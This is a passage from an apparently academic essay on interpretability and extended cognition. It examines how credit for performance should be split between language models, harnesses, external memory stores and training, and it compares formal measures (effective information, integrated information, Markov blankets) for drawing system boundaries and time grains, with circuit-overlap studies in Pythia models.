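A score can't go above 100, so there was little room left for effort to help, which makes effort and harness look as if they interfere with each other. One way round this is to treat the scores as success rates and convert them to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. More effort alone multiplies the odds by about 3.1, and the other harness alone multiplies them by about 54. If the two effects multiplied, Astra would score 98.9 per cent with both, close to the actual 98.6, so the interaction almost disappears on this scale. The interaction in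 the invented scores survives the conversion better, since the same calculation predicts 53 for the strong model in the rich harness, far short of 90. A researcher who reports an interaction should check that it survives a change of scale.

Even a large and robust interaction does not show how the system works. The model may find the solution itself while the rich harness stores its intermediate conclusions, and only the strong model reaches conclusions worth storing. Or the harness may contain a solver that finds the solution, and only the strong model can write requests in the right format. Either arrangement could produce the four scores in the table.

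Training can also create an interaction between a model and its harness. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so they may do badly without it partly because they weren't trained to work that way. If so, part of the credit for the combination belongs to the training procedure that fitted the model to that kind of harness. Testing this would require a second version of the model that differed only in having been trained without its earlier reasoning, and outside researchers can't make one.

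The harnesses in a swap test should also have the same computing budget. Zhu and Cai note that comparisons with equal computation cast doubt on some reported gains from groups of cooperating agents. The extra computation may produce the gains, and dividing the work among agents may add little.

### Supplying a result, preserving one, or doing part of the work

Wu distinguishes three things that an external resource might do for a model. It might provide a finished result, preserve a result that the model produced, or carry out part of the inference needed to reach one. A gap in performance can't tell these apart, because in all three cases the system does worse once the resource is gone. The differences show up when a researcher checks where the information came from. For a puzzle game they might look like this:

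| What the resource does | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a result | The harness's prompt contains the rules of the game | Was the information there before the model's first move? |
| Preserves a result | The harness returns the model's own notes at each turn | Did the information first appear in the model's output? |
| Does part of the inference | A search program finds the shortest route through a maze | Does the resource return something that neither the model nor the game had given it? |

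Retained reasoning looks like preservation. The model worked something out, the harness kept it, and the model used it again at the next move. Sol did worse when it lost its old reasoning because it needed that reasoning to use its capacity, but this doesn't show that the harness had been doing the learning. Wu makes the general point that the component that preserves a representation may not be the one that generated it.

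Compaction is harder to classify. Whatever writes the summary selects which discoveries about the game to keep, and that selection is part of learning the game. The credit stays with the model if it writes its own summaries, but some of it belongs to the summariser if that is a separate system.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model can run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. It then checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says these results are the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. The programs did part of the inference, but Astra had written them. An account of a single move should therefore name the program that found the route, while an account of how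 the system came to play the game should name the model that wrote that program.

### Using a map and making one

Wu's main argument concerns credit for learning. A system that uses a representation well need not be able to acquire another one like it.

In a simple example, two systems have the same correct map of six places and the same search procedure. The places form 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not be joined by a passage. For each pair, both systems can determine whether the places connect directly, whether one can be reached from the other, and which route is shortest. They give the same answers to all 45 questions. Both compute their answers instead of looking up stored ones, and both can find routes the mapmaker never thought of.

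Both systems now receive reports about a different network of six places, stating whether a passage connects each of the 15 pairs. The first system records the reports in a new map. The second keeps using the old map because it has no procedure for turning reports into a map, even though these reports contain all the information it would need.

No test on the old map could have revealed this difference, since the systems had already agreed on all 45 answers. Harder questions about that map wouldn't help, because the systems differ in what they do with new evidence, and such questions supply none. Wu adds that both systems might have learned the first map in the same way before someone disabled the second one's ability to learn, so a history of having learned would not distinguish them either.

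Wu acknowledges that the argument doesn't show that any actual model resembles the second system, and accepts that, given other evidence, a capacity to learn can be the best explanation of what a model does. A pair of systems invented to differ proves very little about what a real model lacks. But Wu claims only that good use of a map doesn't guarantee the ability to make one, and a single possible counterexample is enough to establish that.

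Knowing a mechanism can also justify credit for cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a researcher establishes that the map user runs breadth-first search, which visits every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. The first route it finds to a place must then be a shortest one. If the map is accurate, the researcher can credit the system with all the shortest routes without testing any of them.

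Wu's example from a real network is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Nanda and colleagues identified the procedure it had learned and tested their finding by ablation. Their account explains why the network gets the pairs it didn't train on right, but gives no reason to think the trained network could work out a different operation from a few examples.

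### What Othello-GPT shows

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a language model called Othello-GPT on records of games of Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs on a board. The records list only moves, but the researchers found information about the state of the board in the model's activations. When they changed this information, the model's predictions of legal moves changed too, even for board positions that ordinary play can't reach, which shows that the model uses the information.

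Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, took the work as support for the claim that "LLMs build world models" and, with some qualifications, as a sign that they understand the world. Wu asks which system deserves credit for what. The trained network uses a representation of the board to predict moves, so it gets credit for applying that representation. The representation formed during training, so the network and its training procedure together get credit for acquiring it. This larger system exists only during training.

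None of this shows that the finished network could infer the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember a new rule after a reset, and Ng didn't claim that it could. But readers may take the present tense in "builds world models" literally and credit the network they are using with work that the training procedure did.

A network with fixed weights may still be able to acquire something. Wu cites von Oswald and colleagues, who studied attention mechanisms that carry out something like gradient-based learning within a forward pass. A direct test for Othello-GPT would put records of games with one altered rule in its context window. If its internal board began to follow the new rule, and changing that board still changed the predicted moves, the network itself would have acquired something.

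ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing acquisition than Othello-GPT does, because nobody tells the player the rules. The player also has to choose what to try. Wu shows that this is an additional ability by comparing two learners that may each ask 16 questions about an unknown category. One asks about all 16 possible objects and identifies the category. The other asks about the same uninformative object 16 times and learns nothing, although it could have learned the category from good examples. Astra's results are evidence that the model and harness together have both abilities. Wu likewise credits success on an earlier ARC benchmark, where systems infer a rule from supplied examples, to the whole procedure of model, search, selection and interpreter.

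### Whether an outside memory can belong to the system

A harness that preserves results is a kind of external memory. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the parity principle, which says that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head. Their example is Otto, who relies on a notebook because his memory is failing.

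*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) sets out the conditions that make the notebook part of Otto's memory. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he reads. Clark and Chalmers also suggest, more tentatively, that he must have consciously endorsed the information in the past.

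Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that coupling is not constitution. However fast and reliable the connection between Otto and his notebook, the notebook may only supply information to a process in his head. Otto might also carry a reading lamp constantly and be unable to read his notes without it, but the lamp is no part of his memory. A defender of parity can answer that the notebook does a memory's job and the lamp doesn't. This answer depends on what the notebook does, because a close connection isn't enough by itself. Mutual manipulability won't settle the question, because the experimenter has to draw the boundary before interpreting the results.

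Experiments can at least show whether an agent uses its store. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, had GPT-4o-mini look up values on pages of ten items each. With 500 items made of random numbers and letters, the agent read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent, which shows that the agent had been relying on it.

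It didn't always do so. When the pages held encyclopaedia facts, which the model largely knew from training, it often ignored the store and used up its budget generating answers of its own. With 200 items, accuracy was as follows:

| | One-level index | Two-level index |
|---|---|---|
| Plain integers | 100% | 100% |
| Encyclopaedia facts | 100% | 27% |

If we read the table as a swap test, the whole 73-point loss comes from combining familiar content with a two-level index. Mainen blames the familiar content because the same two-level index worked perfectly with integers, but familiar content caused no trouble with a one-level index.

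Mainen holds that the parity principle applies directly to an agent with an indexed file store, making the agent and its store a different cognitive system from the model alone. The encyclopaedia results suggest that this claim needs qualifying, because the agent consulted its store or ignored it depending on the topic and the index, whereas Otto rarely acts without his notebook. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the same files could be part of the agent's memory for one task and not for the next.

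### Speed of access as a test for working memory

Khan and Lipizzi propose using speed to decide which outside stores are eligible to be an agent's working memory. A store is eligible if reading and writing take little time compared with one step of reasoning, and it becomes working memory if the harness is set up to consult it. They use "working memory" to mean a role in the agent's architecture and don't claim that it resembles human working memory.

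They turn this into a number. Suppose memory may take up at most a share β of the total time. If one reasoning step takes time r and one lookup takes time c, the number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

affordable lookups = β ÷ (1 − β) × r ÷ c

If lookups can take up 10 per cent of a one-second reasoning step, an agent can make about 950 lookups per step in a memory store inside its own program, searched with a small local model. With a store on a remote server, searched through another remote service, it can make only 0.36 per step, so it has to ration them. Khan and Lipizzi count the first store as eligible to be part of the agent, and treat a slow remote store as a tool that the agent consults. Khan developed the fast store used in their measurements, but any store of similar speed would do as well under the formula.

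Their main experiment gave a model 24 security alerts to deal with over four turns. Half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts, and the model could see only the last four exchanges. Before the model's decision to investigate took effect, a piece of code checked the store to see whether the agent had already investigated the same thing. The code could spend only 100 milliseconds per turn on these checks. The researchers varied nothing except the delay of each lookup:

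| Added delay per lookup | Repeated investigations, out of 12 duplicates |
|---|---|
| None or 5 ms | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

Speed changed the outcome only through the time limit. The store gave the same answers at every speed, and a slow store did harm only because the code skipped checks that would have taken too long. The fastest condition used about 19 lookups. If the code had waited 110 milliseconds for each one, the run would have taken about two seconds longer and the agent would presumably have repeated no work. The experiment shows that skipped checks cause repeated work, but not that a slower store plays a different role when the agent does consult it.

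Another condition suggests that per-step access wasn't essential either. When the harness retrieved the store's contents once at the start of each turn, the agent repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the fast store. Retrieving once per turn can still miss duplicates within the turn, so frequent checks should matter more in longer turns.

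Khan and Lipizzi themselves show that speed isn't sufficient. They gave four models a conversation about planning a trip, in which the user stated five requirements early on and asked for them again at the end. The models could see only the last four messages, and without a memory they recalled none of the requirements. With a fast store they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average. Every requirement they missed was in the store, but each model read it only once, through a tool that returned at most eight items, and duplicates took up some of those places. The models also recalled all five requirements without a store when they had to restate them in every reply. The proposal therefore has a second part, about how the harness is set up.

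The first part has the odd consequence that moving a model to slower hardware can turn the same store from a borderline case into clear working memory, even though every computation and lookup gives the same result as before. At a 10 per cent share, a store that takes 110 milliseconds per lookup allows about one lookup during a one-second step and about ten during a ten-second step. Khan and Lipizzi accept this, and argue that working memory has always been relative to the pace of the thinker. The rule is reasonable for engineers, who need to know how often an agent can check something without taking up too much of a step. It is a poor test for mechanistic explanation, because the same parts carry the information and do the same things with it on both machines.

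The proposal doesn't answer Adams and Aizawa either, and Khan and Lipizzi don't claim that it does. They say that a fast store fills the same role as the context window when one describes the agent step by step, and that this conclusion holds only for people who already define working memory by its role. Given that definition, the better experiment is to change what the store contains, for example by planting a false record that the agent has already investigated a new alert. If the agent then skips the alert, the system relies on the store, whether the lookup took 0.1 or 100 milliseconds.

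In the alerts experiment, the code relies on the store, not the model. The models recognised about five of the 12 duplicates from what they could still see, and the code caught the other seven or so by checking the store and blocking the investigation. Khan and Lipizzi accept that the store did not make the model smarter. In their clearest case of working memory, therefore, the model never reads the memory during the check. "The agent remembers what it has investigated" is true of the model with its harness and store, but not of the model alone.

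## Formal measures that select a boundary or a time grain

In the cases so far, a researcher chose the boundary and the time steps, and experiments could only sort the parts inside the boundary. Some theorists hope to derive both choices from the system by measuring how strongly its parts affect one another and calculating which grouping or step size scores best. The answer to whether a file store belongs to an agent would then not depend on the researcher. Four proposals are precise enough to try on small examples.

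### Near-decomposability

The economist Herbert Simon set out the oldest of the four measures in 1962. He described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the two cubicles in one room start at 26 and 18 degrees, and the two in another start at 16 and 12. After a few hours, both cubicles in the first room will be close to 22 degrees, and both in the second will be close to 14. After a few days, the whole building will be close to 18.

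Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact much more strongly within groups than between them. Over a short time, each group behaves almost independently of the others, while over a long time groups affect one another only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. The structure therefore suggests a time grain as well as a boundary. In a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature from day to day, but following it over the first hour takes one per cubicle.

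To find the groups, a researcher has to measure the strength of every link and ignore those below a cut-off. The exact cut-off hardly matters if the strengths fall into separate bands. In water, the covalent bonds inside a molecule are many times as strong as the hydrogen bonds between molecules, so any cut-off in between gives the same molecules. If the strengths vary smoothly, the groups depend on which cut-off the researcher chooses.

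GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so patching every link is feasible for a given set of prompts. But each layer reads a residual stream that all earlier layers have written to, and there may be no gap between strong and weak links. Simon's point about short and long times doesn't apply to a forward pass, because each layer runs only once and nothing has time to settle. Simon also suggested that we may see hierarchies so often because systems without them are too complicated for us to understand, a doubt that applies to circuits too.

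### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system. Anyone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. If A affects B and B affects C, with no other links, then B is a blanket between A and C.

*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes Markov blankets as a criterion for where a mind ends, with perception and action as the boundary. It concludes that the boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes objects outside the person. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used the same formalism to argue that perception and action separate the mind from its surroundings. Since both sides of the argument can use Markov blankets, the formalism probably doesn't settle where the mind ends.

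Markov blankets don't determine a single boundary in a transformer, because it has many of them. Once the vectors at every position after layer 7 are known, the activity of layers 1 to 6 adds no information about layers 8 to 12. The same holds after every other layer, so a 12-layer model has at least 11 blankets between its first layer and its last. When the model generates text, the transcript is another blanket, since the weights and the text so far are enough to recompute the activations of earlier passes. This leaves open whether those passes are part of the mechanism. Researchers can identify blankets from the network's wiring, without choosing any prompts, to find where they could draw a boundary without missing any influence across it.

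### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed comparing descriptions of a system by their effective information. The researcher sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records what comes next. Effective information is the amount that knowing the state you set tells you about the next one, measured in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

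effective information = average over states of the KL divergence between (next-state probabilities from that state) and (next-state probabilities averaged over all states)

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. A, B and C each lead with equal probability to A, B or C, and D always leads to itself. If the system starts in each state equally often, each state also comes next a quarter of the time.

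| State the researcher sets | Probabilities of A, B, C and D next | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | log₂(4) = 2 bits |

The effective information is (3 × 0.415 + 2) ÷ 4, or 0.81 bits. Grouping A, B and C into a single state gives a coarser system with two states. Each always leads to itself, so the current state determines the next one, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel and his co-authors call this kind of increase causal emergence.

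Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the increase by splitting effective information into two factors:

effective information = size × effectiveness

Size is the logarithm of the number of states. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1, and falls when a state can lead to several others (noise) or when several states lead to the same one (degeneracy). Grouping A, B and C halves the size from 2 bits to 1, but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. The coarse description's advantage in effective information grows with the number of noisy states. With 1,023 noisy states and one state like D, the fine description has about 0.01 bits of effective information, while the coarse one still has 1.

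A forward pass has no noise, so a coarser description of it could gain effective information only by reducing degeneracy. Hoel shows such a gain in a deterministic network of six AND gates. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so many states of the network lead to the same next state. The network has 2.43 bits of effective information at the finest grain and 3 bits when the gates are suitably grouped. GPT-2 small has plenty of degeneracy in the IOI task, since sentences about a store, a park or a school can all lead to "Mary".

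Effective information compares grains for a system whose outer boundary is already set, so it can't be used to choose that boundary. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses integrated information instead, which adds further requirements.

### An output that depends on two steps

A longer time step can do better even without noise or degeneracy. Suppose an output is the exclusive-or of the inputs at two successive steps, meaning it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

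| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both inputs are fair coin flips, the output is 1 half the time whatever the second input is. The second input alone therefore carries 0 bits about the output, and so does the first, but both together carry 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, start from a rule that makes the sum clear:

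information in both inputs = information in the first + what the second adds once you know the first

Riedl and Rosas define synergy as information that is available only from several parts together, and argue that researchers should show some synergy before calling a system's behaviour emergent. For example, neither of two independent, fair bits alone gives any information about their exclusive-or, but together they give one bit, all of it synergy.

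A researcher who looks at one step and averages over everything before it would find no relevant part, as much because of the averaging as because of the one-step window. In any single run, flipping the second input flips the output, so patching would reveal the dependence. But half the flips raise the output and half lower it, so the average effect is zero. Positive and negative edge scores can similarly cancel across token positions.

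A researcher can also find the full bit without lengthening the window. Any device that computes an exclusive-or over time has to store the first input somewhere. If the researcher includes that stored value in the system and varies it, a one-step window starting at the second input is enough. In a language model, the keys and values of earlier tokens serve as this store.

### Integrated information

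Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness, but its mathematics includes a search for both a boundary and a grain. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds that, in principle, one should consider every size of unit, from brain regions down to atoms or smaller, and every time step, from minutes down to microseconds. It selects the combination that maximises a quantity called φs.

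*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) describes how to select a set of units and its grain using φs, a measure from integrated information theory. φs measures how strongly a set as a whole constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts would do with the links between them cut. The calculation uses the cut that makes the least difference. The theory selects a set if its φs is higher than that of every overlapping set, at any grain.

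Their smallest example has two units, each of which will be 1 at the next step with probability 0.95 if both are 1 now, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise. Each unit alone has a φs of 0, and the pair has 0.005. Treating the pair as one larger unit raises φs to 0.788. In a second example, eight units form two mirrored halves that roughly copy each other's state. No set of single units has a φs above 0.135, but treating each half as one unit, with a state that depends on two successive updates, gives 1.118. In this case, φs is higher with larger units and a longer time step than with single units and single updates.

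Marshall and colleagues also require a group to be integrated before it can count as a unit. In another of their examples, four units are linked only horizontally, and the proposed grouping pairs them vertically. Each vertical pair has a φs of zero because its members don't affect each other, so it can't be a unit, whatever the larger system's φs would be. An interpretability researcher could use this rule without the rest of the theory to avoid grouping attention heads that don't affect one another.

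### What a language model would have to supply

Calculating effective information requires a list of states and a way to set the system to each one. In GPT-2 small, the vector at a single position has 768 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10²³¹ states. Most of these states would also be vectors that no prompt produces, which is the usual objection to zero ablation.

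Using tokens as states is more practical. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one could feed them in one at a time, record the next-token probabilities and calculate the effective information exactly. Grouping tokens by part of speech or meaning would then test a coarser grain. Synonyms might behave like A, B and C in the four-state example, if the sampler chooses among them more or less at random and the choice does not affect what follows. But the exact calculation is practical only for one-token prompts, because there are about 10⁶¹ possible prompts as long as the 13-token sentence about flowers.

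Calculating integrated information requires the probability of every transition between a system's states. Marshall and colleagues accept that nobody will have these probabilities for a brain, and say that their principles can serve as heuristic guidance at most. In a neural network, anyone with the weights can calculate any single transition, but the number of candidate systems is a problem. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were a unit with two states, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads to compare, even before any heads were grouped.

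φs also depends on feedback. A forward pass has no feedback, so a cut that blocks influence from later layers to earlier ones makes no difference. By the weakest-link principle, φs is therefore zero for every set of heads, including the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, even though patching shows that these heads work together by any ordinary standard.

Generation creates a feedback loop, because each sampled token goes back in at the first layer. A system that includes the sampler and the transcript, with a whole pass as its time step, could therefore in principle have a φs above zero. The loop carries at most 15.6 bits per pass, because the sampler picks one of 50,257 tokens, and cutting it there would remove all feedback. Strictly, the theory is also about physical units, so its candidate systems would be parts of the chips that run the network. Effective information doesn't need feedback.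 One can calculate it across a layer or across a generated token, though the sampler adds noise to the calculation across a token.

### Recent attempts on language models

So far, researchers have applied relatives of these measures to units and steps chosen in advance. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) looks for synergy between pairs of attention heads, or between pairs of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant, with both members carrying the same information. Riedl and Rosas report that untrained networks lacked this pattern, and that ablating synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant ones.

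That is good evidence that the measure picks out something the model uses, but much weaker evidence about boundaries. The study works with pairs because a full decomposition becomes intractable at about six variables. It also records only the size of each head's output at each token, so a head that copied "Mary" and one that copied "John" could look identical.

*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) rejects full integrated information because it takes too much computation. It instead rewards a model in training for a quantity that takes less computation and is calculated for one output token at a time. This quantity leaves out the test of whether the whole is more than its parts, the step that would select a boundary. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrow a different index from neuroscience and calculate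 it from GPT-2-medium's activations over 256 generated tokens. The index was higher when the model responded to reasoning prompts than when it repeated a word. But part of the index covers only fluctuations with a period of about 7 to 20 tokens, a range that Ugail and Howard chose themselves and recommend varying.

An experiment with groups of agents comes closest to testing a boundary. As Riedl and Rosas describe it, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The test compares the group with its members:

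score = what the group's current error tells you about its later error − the sum of what each agent's current number tells you about it

The score was above zero, which suggests the group had a pattern of its own. A negative score would have been harder to interpret. If the group's error carried 1 bit about its future and all ten agents carried that same bit, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9, which could hide real synergy. The result also depends on the researcher's decision to describe the group by its error.

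### The distribution of interventions

The most serious objection to effective information is that its result depends on how often the researcher sets each state. In the four-state example, the researcher sets D a quarter of the time in the fine description but half the time in the coarse one, which has only two states. This difference accounts for the coarse description's entire gain. If the researcher keeps all four states but sets D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the fine description also gives 1 bit. If the researcher keeps the two coarse states but sets D only a quarter of the time, the coarse description gives 0.81 bits.

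Hoel defends equal frequencies by noting that a randomised trial assigns treatments in the same way. The result then depends only on what each state leads to, not on how common the state is. He also compares a coarse description to a code that uses the full capacity of a noisy telephone line. In the example the capacity is 1 bit, and with equal frequencies only the coarse description reaches it. This explains the increase, but a critic can accept the explanation and still point out that the fine description does just as well when the frequencies can be chosen freely.

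Comolatti and Hoel offer a broader defence of causal emergence in *Consilience in Causation* (2025). They tried more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, under various assumptions about how to apply them, and all of them could be higher at a coarse grain. Effective information was the most conservative. Causal emergence therefore does not depend on a single formula, but the best grain for a particular system may still depend on the measure used.

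Even effective information and effectiveness can rank the same descriptions differently. *Flickering Emergences* describes a version of the theory that compares effectiveness, which leaves out the factor for size. Suppose states A and B each lead at random to A or B, while C and D each lead only to themselves.

| Description | Effective information | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.5 bits | 0.75 |
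| A and B grouped | 1.58 bits | 1 |
| A, B and C grouped | 1 bit | 1 |

Grouping A, B and C is a mistake on the first measure, but on the second it is an improvement and as good as grouping only A and B.

Changes to φs have had similar effects. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) refines the measure and reapplies it to a pair of noisy AND units. The larger unit had scored higher under the earlier version, but under the refined one the result depends on how noisy the AND units are.

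For a language model, the distribution of interventions is the set of prompts or activations that the researcher tries, so this objection brings back the choice of environment. In the exclusive-or example, suppose the first input is 1 with probability 0.9 and the second is still a fair coin flip. The second input alone then carries 0.53 bits of information about the output, and the first alone still carries none. A researcher who studied the inputs one at a time in only this environment would conclude that the first step was irrelevant.

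### The size of the search

Marshall and colleagues give a formula for the number of ways to define one larger unit from smaller ones:

possible definitions = 2^(2^(number of smaller units × number of updates)) − 2

Two units over one update allow 14 definitions, few enough for anyone to check them all. Two units over two updates allow 65,534. Each half of their eight-unit example has four units over two updates, which allows about 10⁷⁷. They tried one promising definition and acknowledge that the result shows only that some coarse description beats the finest one, not that theirs is the best.

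Building large units in stages can reduce the number of possible definitions, but only when the intermediate groups themselves qualify as units. Four units over one update allow 65,534 definitions. Combining them first into two pairs allows 14 definitions for each pair and 14 for the whole, or 2,744 combinations.

A proof can sometimes replace the search over sets of units. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours. If the ring has at least eight units and their number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring has a higher φs than any smaller set of its units. A ring of 40 units has over a trillion such sets, and the proof covers them all. It relies on every unit following the same simple rule, and a trained network lacks that regularity.

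### One boundary for every behaviour

Integrated information theory doesn't allow the sets of components it selects as systems to overlap, but circuits often do. Some components of Llama-3.2-3B appeared in all six of Li and Subramani's circuits, so a rule that assigned each component to one system would get at least five of those circuits wrong.

Marshall and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic units, which on their theory account for its experience, from the extrinsic units that experimenters find useful. Their winning grain identifies the intrinsic units, and they don't intend it for choosing the grain of a mechanistic explanation. For example, if the brain's intrinsic units were small columns of neurons, their time step might be around 30 milliseconds. A neuroscientist would still need shorter steps to explain how ion channels open and longer ones to explain slow rhythms. Marshall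 and colleagues suggest looking for extrinsic units at grains where φs is higher than at most finer or coarser grains. A system can have several such grains.

Hoel's recent work also moves away from selecting a single scale. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) treats the scales of a system, such as a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system, as slices of one larger object and asks which of them contribute something of their own. *Quantifying emergent complexity* develops the theory and replies to the claim that no level of a complex system is privileged. Most possible groupings of a computer's logic gates are random and explain nothing, so a theory that rules them out is useful even if several scales remain.

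It is unclear how many useful coarse scales a language model has. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes the view that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph can describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. If that is right, every coarse description will omit something that matters for some prompt, although it might still describe a narrow behaviour well.

None of the four measures refers to a particular output, so a researcher studying a narrow behaviour has to build that behaviour into the measure. For example, one could calculate how much information different groupings of heads give about the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" over the IOI prompts, and choose the grouping that gives the most. This would help to choose the grain, but the researcher would already have chosen the candidate system, the prompts and the contrast, much as in an ordinary circuit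 search.

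## Checking whether an explanation survives a change of boundary

To find out how much an explanation depends on the chosen system, prompts, baseline or window, a researcher can change one of these choices, search for the parts again and compare the two lists. The lists will rarely match exactly, for one or more of four reasons:

- The model uses a different mechanism under each condition.
- The model uses one mechanism, but the search found two different subgraphs that can carry it out.
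- The change altered the question, so both lists may be right.
- The search is noisy and would have returned a different list even if nothing had changed.

Noise is the easiest to check. The researcher repeats the search on fresh prompts of the same kind and measures how much the two results overlap. If they share 40 per cent of their edges, an overlap of 37 per cent after switching to a different kind of prompt is weak evidence that the switch mattered.

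Changing the baseline often changes the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons in pretrained models. The two baselines remove different information, so this disagreement doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

To check whether two circuits are different mechanisms or versions of the same one, the researcher can test cross-condition transfer by scoring the circuit found under condition A on the prompts of condition B, and vice versa. A circuit that works equally well on both sets of prompts gives no reason to think that the model handles them differently, even if the two circuits share few edges.

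### One copying task, 75 circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied only how common the prompt words were. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to output the target. The words are random, so their meaning doesn't help. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

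They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with three sets of prompts per condition, which makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The search removes an edge if resampling it barely changes the model's output. The table shows how much the circuits overlapped and how often they produced the right word:

| Model | Edges shared, same band | Edges shared, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other bands |
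|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Two circuits for Pythia-1.4B from different bands share little more than a third of their edges. Two circuits from the same band differ almost as much, and circuits from one band work nearly as well on the others. Comparing edges alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for cases like this, where circuits look specialised although the computation isn't.

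They also looked for edges that the circuits share. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, and 71 per cent in Pythia-70M. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70M. The difference makes sense if several edges can do the same job. Each search would then keep one and discard the others, so few edges would survive all five searches even though the computation is the same.

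In another experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into a run on another to see whether the model would output the first prompt's target. Models above 70M did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The paper reports that edges specific to one band raise accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. This is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but it probably doesn't isolate the edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97 per cent. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the researchers probably added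 every edge outside the strict core, including many that several bands share.

Scores also differed by direction, which the averages in the table do not show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits kept more edges, including most of those in the common-word circuits. Their repeat of the experiment on subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, since circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

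### Whether the method can detect two mechanisms

A method that never detects a difference in function would have produced the same result. So Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a task that requires two different rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

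They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked whether the two rules used different parts of the model. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the feed-forward blocks in the same layers did the opposite.

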